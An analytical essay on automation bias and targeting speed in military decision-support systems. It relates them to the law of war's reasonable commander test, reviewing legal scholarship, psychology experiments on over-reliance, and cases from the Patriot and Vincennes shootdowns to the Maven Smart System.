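# Automation bias, targeting speed and the "reasonable commander" in the law of war

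## The reasonable commander test and the argument that AI undermines it

Lawyers use the reasonable commander test to judge attacks under the law of war (international humanitarian law). They consider what a competent commander, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available, would have decided. Armed forces now give commanders decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a human. Some legal scholars and political theorists argue that this software weakens the independent judgement the test presupposes, while others reply that commanders never had much independent judgement.

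A hypothetical case illustrates the dispute. A commander has one minute to approve a strike on a four-storey building before the aircraft overhead runs short of fuel. Software has combined drone video, intercepted calls and records of past strikes, and has flagged the building as an enemy command post with a score of 87 out of 100. The screen also shows a recommended bomb and an estimate of three civilian deaths. An analyst wrote the previous evening that families might be sheltering in the basement, but that note is two folders away.

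By now the building has passed through most of a formal process called the joint targeting cycle. *Proportionality under Pressure*, by the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey (2025), describes the cycle's six phases, which overlap and repeat. Commanders set objectives; staff develop and rank targets; analysts work out which weapons would be suitable; the force assigns aircraft or artillery; units carry out the strike; staff assess the result. A target nomination is a person, object or place put forward for attack before anyone has approved striking it. In the invented case, software produced the nomination, the choice of bomb and the casualty estimate, so the plan is nearly complete when it reaches the commander.

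Suppose the commander looks at the score and approves the attack without opening the note, and there were families in the basement. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output even when contrary information is available. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission. An error of omission occurs if, for example, software that should warn when civilians enter the strike area gives no warning as a bus unloads outside, and nobody halts the attack although the bus is plain to see on the video. Such omissions often result from complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because they assume it is working correctly. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement.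 For example, after the software has been wrong once, a commander might ignore its correct warning that a building is a clinic.

### The legal standard

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. These duties apply at the time of decision, so a strike that harms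 no civilians can still breach Article 57 if nobody checked the target.

The Protocol never mentions a reasonable commander; courts and commentators supplied that standard. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the tribunal asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and appeals to common sense and good faith. Ian Henderson and Kate Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, describe the resulting test as "objective but qualified". It is objective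 because commanders are compared with what a hypothetical reasonable commander would have concluded, so sincerity alone does not excuse them. It is qualified because this hypothetical person has a commander's training and experience, and knows only what a commander in that position could have known.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. The July 2023 revision of the Department of Defense Law of War Manual requires much the same of them. It prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, calls for feasible precautions, and requires decisions to be made in good faith on the information available at the time. Under a presumption introduced in that revision, decision-makers must treat a person or object as protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

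The test only works if the commander has information, time to use it, and their own judgement to apply to it. In the hypothetical strike, the information is in an unopened folder, the commander has one minute, and their own judgement is whatever they would have thought before seeing the number 87.

The test allows commanders to rely on intelligence officers, targeting staff and lawyers, as they always have. The law also makes allowance for haste and error. A standard remains valid when people fail to meet it, as a speed limit does when drivers speed. The more serious possibility is that AI changes the standard itself. If every competent commander defers to the software, deference becomes the norm by which commanders are judged. And if tempo, the rate at which forces nominate, approve and strike targets, leaves one minute for each decision, a two-minute check may no longer count as feasible.

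### Schwarz on speed, screens and practice

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine can act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), the political theorist Elke Schwarz sees the same problem in programmes that let software preselect possible targets at an accelerating pace. One of them is Project Maven, which later gave rise to the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and data platform. A person still approves the strike, but moral deliberation is slow and speed is the system's selling point. Schwarz also draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who used the term "Promethean shame" for the inferiority that people feel before their own perfectible products. She argues that people who feel this shame are more inclined to look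 to machines for authority and absolution.

Schwarz next argues that software works with what it can count, so anything that can't be converted into data is lost before the commander sees it, and the interface presents the rest in a form that invites action. She compares this to the red symbol on a phone's messaging app, which its owner learns to anticipate and answer. Her argument relies heavily on this analogy, but she concedes that most research on the effect concerns commercial interfaces and that there is too little on military ones. She thinks extending the findings to military interfaces is "not a stretch". She may be right, but this is still an inference from research on commercial interfaces.

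Schwarz also argues that "ethical muscle memory" atrophies in operators who work inside digital systems that make morally relevant decisions for them. She quotes the phrase from David Whetham, a scholar of military ethics, who uses it to describe how people find it easier to do the right thing in a situation they have already engaged with. Losing the capacity for moral judgement through lack of practice is usually called moral deskilling. Schwarz's empirical support for this argument is thin. She draws on Missy Cummings, an engineer who in 2004 listed skill degradation among the drawbacks of decision support in time-critical work, but Schwarz herself extends the point from skill in general to ethical reasoning.

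Schwarz's most concrete example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his co-author Patrick Ulam. The module compares a proposed strike with coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and shows on the operator's screen whether permission to fire is granted or denied, with a tab for more information. Two operators together can override it. Arkin and Ulam meant this to keep responsibility with the operator. Schwarz objects that the operator knows little beyond what the screen displays, and that the module would not catch a misidentified target or a limit on civilian deaths that someone had set too high.

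Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, apply the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how moral inhibitions weaken in mass violence to autonomous weapons. Because these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, the argument applies only partly to decision support. Kelman identified three factors: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. Authorisation ordinarily comes from a superior, but they argue that a computer's apparent superiority has the same effect and makes people of any rank less able to challenge it. Routinisation reduces the number of points at which anyone has to decide, and so the opportunities for moral questions to arise. They see dehumanisation in the treatment of both the target, who becomes a pattern in data, and the operator, who becomes a component of the system.

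The historical cases cited for this argument include the American body count in Vietnam, which one US medic remembered as "a real incentivizing of death", and the drone programme, whose machinery, Barack Obama later said, "started becoming too easy". These cases make the process believable, but they also show that it can happen without AI, so how much AI adds remains unclear.

By 2025 the claim about speed had become stronger. Schwarz, in *On the new demise of ethics*, calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". She sees ethics as an open-ended practice among people who must answer to one another, and moral agency as having the space to reflect on one's own position and that of others. In her view, cost-benefit calculation is a different activity, however well someone does it. "Utterly" seems too strong as a description of any particular headquarters. Software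 that cuts two days of analysis to an hour could give the commander more time to think, if the force chose to use the saved time that way. Much of her case rests on the observation that forces buy the software to strike faster, which is a fact about procurement and orders more than about computation.

### Numbers, and reasons the commander cannot see

Dorsey's concern is closer to the legal text. Proportionality requires comparing civilian lives with military gain, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey warns that decision-support systems may reduce this comparison to a numerical computation and sideline the legal and ethical reasoning it requires. She treats AI as the latest example of a longstanding habit of quantification, which also includes casualty-estimation models, blast-radius calculations and the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The cut-off value, which US doctrine had dropped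 by 2018, was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. It did not change what the law permitted, but a cut-off of ten can make an estimate of three deaths seem low.

The psychological mechanism is anchoring, in which the first piece of information a person receives influences every later estimate. In the hypothetical case, the commander reads an estimate of three deaths before thinking about the building. News of families in the basement should prompt a new estimate, but an anchored commander only raises the old one to five. The figure also draws attention too early to whether three deaths would be excessive, which matters only after someone has considered whether a smaller bomb or a later strike would cause none.

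Dorsey accepts that the same tools can improve battlefield awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. Written estimates also have an advantage over hunches that she tends to pass over in her argument, because an investigator can compare them with what happened.

Opacity makes it harder for a commander to move away from an anchor, because the commander cannot examine reasons that the system does not give. The score of 87 might rest on military radio traffic from the roof or on the habits of someone who lives there. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS means autonomous weapon systems), Marta Bo (2025) notes that regularly changing one's phone number can, with other indicators, lead a targeting system to class a person as a combatant. Some opacity comes from secrecy, some from machine-learning methods whose workings even their engineers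 cannot follow, and some from screens with no room for an explanation.

Commanders have long acted on reports whose sources they could not see, so opacity alone does not make reliance unreasonable. But an intelligence officer who is protecting an informant can still answer questions, such as how old the report is and whether the source has been wrong before. For software, a known track record might partly substitute for those answers. Bo doubts this because an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in the new circumstances that war constantly produces.

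### Heller, Bo and the human baseline

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an unrealistic human. According to his article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the critics implicitly assume a soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on that reasoning, although decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists.

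Some of Heller's evidence concerns anchoring. In one set of experiments, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system judged aircraft whose movements gave mixed signals about whether they were friendly. Misleading information harmed their judgments more the earlier it appeared. In a shipboard simulation, trained officers assessing incoming aircraft ignored base rates (how common a thing is to begin with) and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as prone to this as novices. Heller also cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed dozens of civilians. According to the account he relies on, the attackers took a type of arch on the building as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, though buildings across the region have such arches.

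Heller also does not think that training will fix this. Teaching people about biases or giving them feedback does little, and holding them accountable helps only somewhat. He finds one promising remedy for distortion by emotion, which is to change the setting in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food first, but he adds that soldiers in combat do not get to choose their setting. Heller was writing about autonomous weapons, and this objection applies much less to a commander using decision support, because the armed force decides what the commander's screen shows and in what order.

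Bo argues, without defending the idealised soldier, that human and machine targeting are hard to separate for comparison because armed forces mostly combine the two. Humans label the training data and write the target profiles, the software's output then shapes what other humans choose, and errors by either can lead to errors by the other. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to use as a baseline. Bo cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who argues that the design of such tools affects how reasonable the resulting decisions are. If so, the software is part of what the test has to assess, as well as part of the circumstances in which the commander acts.

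One of Heller's own examples, a RAND Corporation hypothetical, supports her. A commander hunting three enemy officials receives a report of three men in a white Jeep with a black roof. A decision-support system indicates that the officials are probably using such a Jeep. The commander orders a strike without asking how many cars in the area fit that description. Most of them do, and the strike kills civilians. Heller correctly classifies this as human neglect of base rates. But the system prompted the inference that the commander failed to question, so the error can't be properly counted as only human or only machine.

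In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) grants that Bo is right to ask how people and machines work together. He says it is an empirical question whether decision support hampers or enables commanders. He argues that automation bias causes trouble only when the recommendation is inaccurate. When it is accurate, the danger is undertrust, his term for algorithm aversion, and the human is likely to be the problem.

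This is sound as a claim about casualties, but it does not fully answer the legal worry. The commander does not know at the time which recommendations are accurate, and Article 57 governs how they are checked. Someone who approves a correct nomination without reading it has been lucky, unless the system's record in similar conditions was good enough to make relying on it reasonable. The possible mistakes also differ legally. A commander who ignores a sound warning about civilians may breach several rules protecting them, whereas one who rejects a sound nomination loses a military opportunity but ordinarily breaches none of those rules.

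In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) complain that Heller "pathologizes the human agent in war as not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". Heller quotes this passage and replies that they offer no evidence that training can remove the flaws. On the material he cites, his argument is stronger, but it does not follow that commanders' judgement is worthless or that software does not make it worse.

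Deskilling may also lie less in individual commanders than in the institution around them. A headquarters decides how many nominations each officer reviews in a shift, who receives the analyst's note, and which casualty figure triggers a call to a superior, so an officer with good judgement may get no occasion to use it. Renic and Schwarz offer some support for this view. They say that routinisation works on organisations as well as individuals, by splitting design, programming and the setting of parameters among many people. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how the people involved experience the division of labour. The specialist who prepared the target may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may believe the estimate was good, and everyone can conclude that the fault lay elsewhere.

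If the individual account is right and judgement decays in the person, an officer who has spent years approving targets nominated by a machine should reason poorly about civilian harm even with a whole day to do it. If the institutional account is right, the same officer should reason well again when given time and a full file on the target. Schwarz's argument for individual atrophy needs a comparison of this kind, but her texts don't include one.

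### Claims that evidence can settle, and claims it cannot

Heller is about half right that his own position is falsifiable and his critics' is not. Experiments could not refute the part of Schwarz's case that concerns what moral judgement is, such as the claims that following a rule differs from taking responsibility for a death and that ethics is a practice and not a calculation. Nor could they refute Bo's objection that complying with proportionality takes more than classifying objects. Heller describes his own view as consequentialist and cares whether fewer civilians die, so no measured error rate would settle this disagreement. Laboratory results also cannot settle whether the law requires a commander to evaluate a recommendation personally or only to rely on a trustworthy source, because that depends on how treaty text and court judgments are interpreted.

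The remaining questions are empirical. Studies can test whether commanders accept wrong recommendations when contrary information is in front of them, and whether a one-minute deadline makes them worse at rejecting those recommendations. They can also test whether a displayed casualty estimate skews later estimates towards it or trained people correct for it, and whether explanations help commanders catch errors or only make the advice more persuasive. Schwarz and Dorsey need evidence of at least some of these problems, since a theory of judgement does not by itself show that commanders are losing theirs. Heller's claim that decision support could "enable" a commander also depends on how accurate the system is in the conditions of its use, and on whether the user can tell when it has gone wrong.

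## Experiments on how people rely on machine advice

Psychologists began measuring automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

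Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid did better on the 88 than students without it. But they overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid missed, against 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aided students' total score was still higher (88.7 against 83.7), which fits Kevin Jon Heller's argument that the human may do worse alone. Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

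*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) summarises later reviews of this research, which found that people over-rely more on systems with a good record and when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Both experts and novices do this. A 2026 medical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

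### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) presents the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education. They came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

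After five practice rounds, each person classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of the trials counted (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

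These percentages are low partly because the totals include every easier round with AI advice, and the advice was right, so could not mislead anyone, in about half of them. The researchers' statistical model covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. It gives 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

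Even the higher figures include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so the advice could not mislead them. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, little better than chance. If each group was as accurate in the timed rounds, wrong advice overturned a correct first answer about one time in ten among cadets and one time in three among the public. This rough calculation suggests that the published rates understate both the danger of wrong advice and the cadets' advantage.

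The figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are much less informative. They amount to roughly 90% of the trials in which the advice was right. That many people cannot have started with the wrong answer and then refused correction, so the count must include people whose first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who classified every aircraft correctly would count as averse whenever the AI was right, despite agreeing with it. The figures therefore can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

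A different result bears more directly on reasonable reliance. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public. A competent commander should care about a system's testing record, so the cadets were behaving sensibly on the information they had. In this experiment, however, trusting the tested adviser more did not help them, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right under both descriptions.

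Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower error rate, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Most were in their early twenties and had never commanded anyone in war.

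The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after an adviser had given advice. It also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The time limits of 10 and 7 seconds apparently varied together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could explain worse results in the harder rounds.

### The effect of a deadline

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people the same task with or without time pressure. The results come from 316 online participants, who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using on-screen rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could still answer after it ran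 out, while others saw no clock. The study measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants matched.

| | Accuracy without clock | Accuracy with clock | Over-reliance without clock | Over-reliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

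When people saw the advice at the start, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points. The increase was smaller, and only marginally significant, when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Time pressure hardly reduced the accuracy of people with AI advice, but people without advice did much worse. In this task, people in a hurry did better with a fairly good adviser than alone, even though they exercised less independent judgement. These results give some support both to Elke Schwarz's claim that speed displaces deliberation and to Heller's claim that the machine can still improve the outcome.

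An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, bears on whether judgement recovers when time pressure ends. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and over-reliance on advice given at the start did not rise significantly in the timed blocks. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept much the same speed after it was removed. They may have just learned the task, and twenty minutes of treating aliens is very different from years of approving targets. Still, the result is some evidence that giving people more time does not automatically make them work more carefully again, as it would if the schedule were the only problem.

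Other experiments suggest that the effect of a deadline depends on how reliable the machine is and when it gives its advice. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people screened luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Person and machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and found that they used the automation more under time pressure, without significantly changing how they solved the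 problem.

According to Swaroop and colleagues, an experiment by Cao and others found an exception to the general pattern: people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider a first answer. A short deadline then favours whatever the person already has in mind, whether that is the machine's score or their own view. The hypothetical commander with one minute to approve a building scored at 87 sees the score first, which is the less favourable order. Asking for a provisional view before revealing the score would take time, about 14 seconds per puzzle in the alien experiment with the clock running. It may also lead experts to pay less attention to good advice, because they have already done the work.

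### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues framed their task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Each participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

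The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, the 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identifications in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 people online did so in 67.3%. Initial accuracy was 72.1% in the laboratory and 65.0% online. In the trials where the robot disagreed, final accuracy was 53.8% in the laboratory and 41.3% online. A human appearance made little difference, since participants advised by a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box still reversed in 65.1% of cases.

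These rates are much higher than at West Point, but the symbol had disappeared, so participants could only compare a faint memory with a second opinion. Those who changed their identification had initially rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept it. Deferring once in those circumstances is understandable, but doing so repeatedly is harder to defend when the adviser disagrees half the time. Participants were not told, however, how often it was right. The experiment is therefore more relevant to commanders who have no usable evidence of their own than to one who leaves an analyst's note unopened. Participants were also less willing to change their identification when they had first identified civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure.

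Research on military personnel has focused more on their attitudes to AI than on how they use it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of US cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and a 2025 survey experiment in the US military by Lushenko alone. In these, respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how it should be used and overseen. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But people can't always tell what has influenced them, so these accounts don't rule out automation bias.

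### Accountability and training

Law works partly by making people answer for their decisions, so it matters whether accountability makes them check machine advice more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is encouraging for the reasonable commander standard, which is a test of the quality of a decision, but it would be less so in a headquarters where superiors ask officers mainly how many targets they have processed.

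Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on how the pilots performed in simulated flights, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so accountability imposed by an experimenter may add little. The same could be true of commanders, who already work under military law.

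Kupfer and colleagues draw a related distinction in *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, between accountability, which is an obligation to justify a decision to someone else, and responsibility for a task, which people can take on themselves. They note that people who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for it, much as they do when they share it with colleagues. If so, the threat of a later investigation may have little effect on an officer who feels that the software has already made the decision.

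Training has a mixed record too. Skitka reports another experiment, in which 144 students used the simulated cockpit with different instructions. Neither telling them that they must verify the aid's directives nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made a significant difference. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but did not help with events that the aid missed. An order to check every nomination may therefore achieve less than its author expects, and even officers who are taught well about the bias may miss what the system fails to flag.

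### A commander with a staff

The West Point rate of 8.3% is not the probability that a commander will approve a bad target, because every cadet had to classify the aircraft before seeing any advice, whereas a commander who receives a finished target file may never form a separate view. In the alien puzzles, participants saw the advice at the start, which is closer to the commander's situation, and over-reliance was 41% to 59%. But the participants were members of the public solving unfamiliar puzzles, and some of the flawed recommendations were merely second best. The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to a headquarters than their size.

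Error rates in the field will also differ from those in the laboratory. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time, which no armed force would knowingly accept. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Better software could therefore produce fewer bad nominations while making commanders more likely to approve each one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes 200 errors in 1,000 nominations and commanders catch half of them, so they approve 100 bad targets. If a better system makes 50 errors and commanders catch only a tenth, they approve 45. Fewer civilians are likely to die under the better system, even though commanders check far less well.

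A staff should catch some of what a commander misses, but just adding people may not help. Skitka found that pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Both students in a pair watched the same display, and the second also had arithmetic problems to do. An intelligence analyst with a separate source offers a better check than another officer reading the same score. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all start from the software's output, their three approvals may be little better as a check than one.

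The experiments that measured error rates used tasks with right and wrong answers. They bear most directly on the duty to verify a target under Article 57, since an aircraft is either friendly or hostile. None asked participants to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage, so Jessica Dorsey's worry about anchoring on a casualty estimate remains largely untested. A direct test would give groups of officers the same strike file with different casualty estimates on the first page, then give them all the same new evidence of families in the basement, and compare how far each group revised its estimate.

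## Targeting speed and errors in systems used in war

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they trusted the classification. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew also lacked the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They were trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

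The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and that some of the crew had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

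The Tornado might have been saved if the crew that shot it down had trusted their system less. More trust might have kept the *Vincennes* crew from firing on the airliner, which supports Kevin Jon Heller's view that trusting a machine too little can also lead to deaths, although they seem to have misread their displays more than they doubted them. Both crews thought they were under attack, had very little time, and fired despite their uncertainty.

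A recent case involved complacency. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. A data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's systems had tagged two returning jets as "unknown". The investigators described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working (quoted in Marine Corps Times, 2025). They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The investigators were not applying the law of war, but they did not accept misleading equipment as an excuse for the captain's decision. They also found that his team could not help him recover an accurate picture of the situation.

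### From detection to approval

The Maven Smart System covers far more of the targeting process than a Patriot battery's computer does. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it processes a target. The platform collects satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. A user then selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and lists the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result on live video.

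Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that after the Pentagon combined Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024, commanders could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before tools like Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend about 33 times as long on each target or handle about 33 times as many. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. It also says that the first day of strikes on Iran was ten times what had been possible before Maven,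 which suggests that the military used much of the time saved to strike more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. This gives some support to Elke Schwarz's claim about why armed forces want speed.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since then. But even perfect object recognition would leave part of the legal question open, because software can correctly label a building without identifying who uses it.

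### What the reported rates count

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both that figure and the figure of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study of the corps for Georgetown University. The 1,000 decisions an hour were a goal the corps had set, and it had not reached that rate in combat.

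The Iran figures are for targets struck. CSIS gives more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare takes the later total of more than 13,000 in 38 days from a White House statement of 8 April; O'Connor gives the same total for the first month. The table shows the average interval for each figure, and how long each person would have per item if 20 people shared the work equally around the clock. The number 20 comes from the exercises, not from a count of the people who reviewed targets in Iran.

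| Reported figure | What it counts | Average interval | Time per item with 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions (a goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |

None of these is a measured review time. Many people can review targets in parallel, and with 2,000 reviewers, even a thousand decisions an hour would leave two hours for each decision. Staff can also prepare targets long before a war, which is especially likely for the first day of a planned campaign. An officer might then take ten seconds to approve a file that three analysts had spent a week checking. But a file might also sit in a database for years without anyone looking at it again.

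Decisions are also different from strikes, since a decision may be a refusal and one strike may need several decisions. Some accounts also blur the difference between nominations and strikes. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The Decoder says the software suggested 1,000 targets. If both were true, commanders approved nearly everything they were offered, but the two may be describing the same number differently. The share of nominations that reviewers reject would be much better evidence of human judgement than the number of strikes, but the Pentagon has not published it.

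### Lavender and the triage trap

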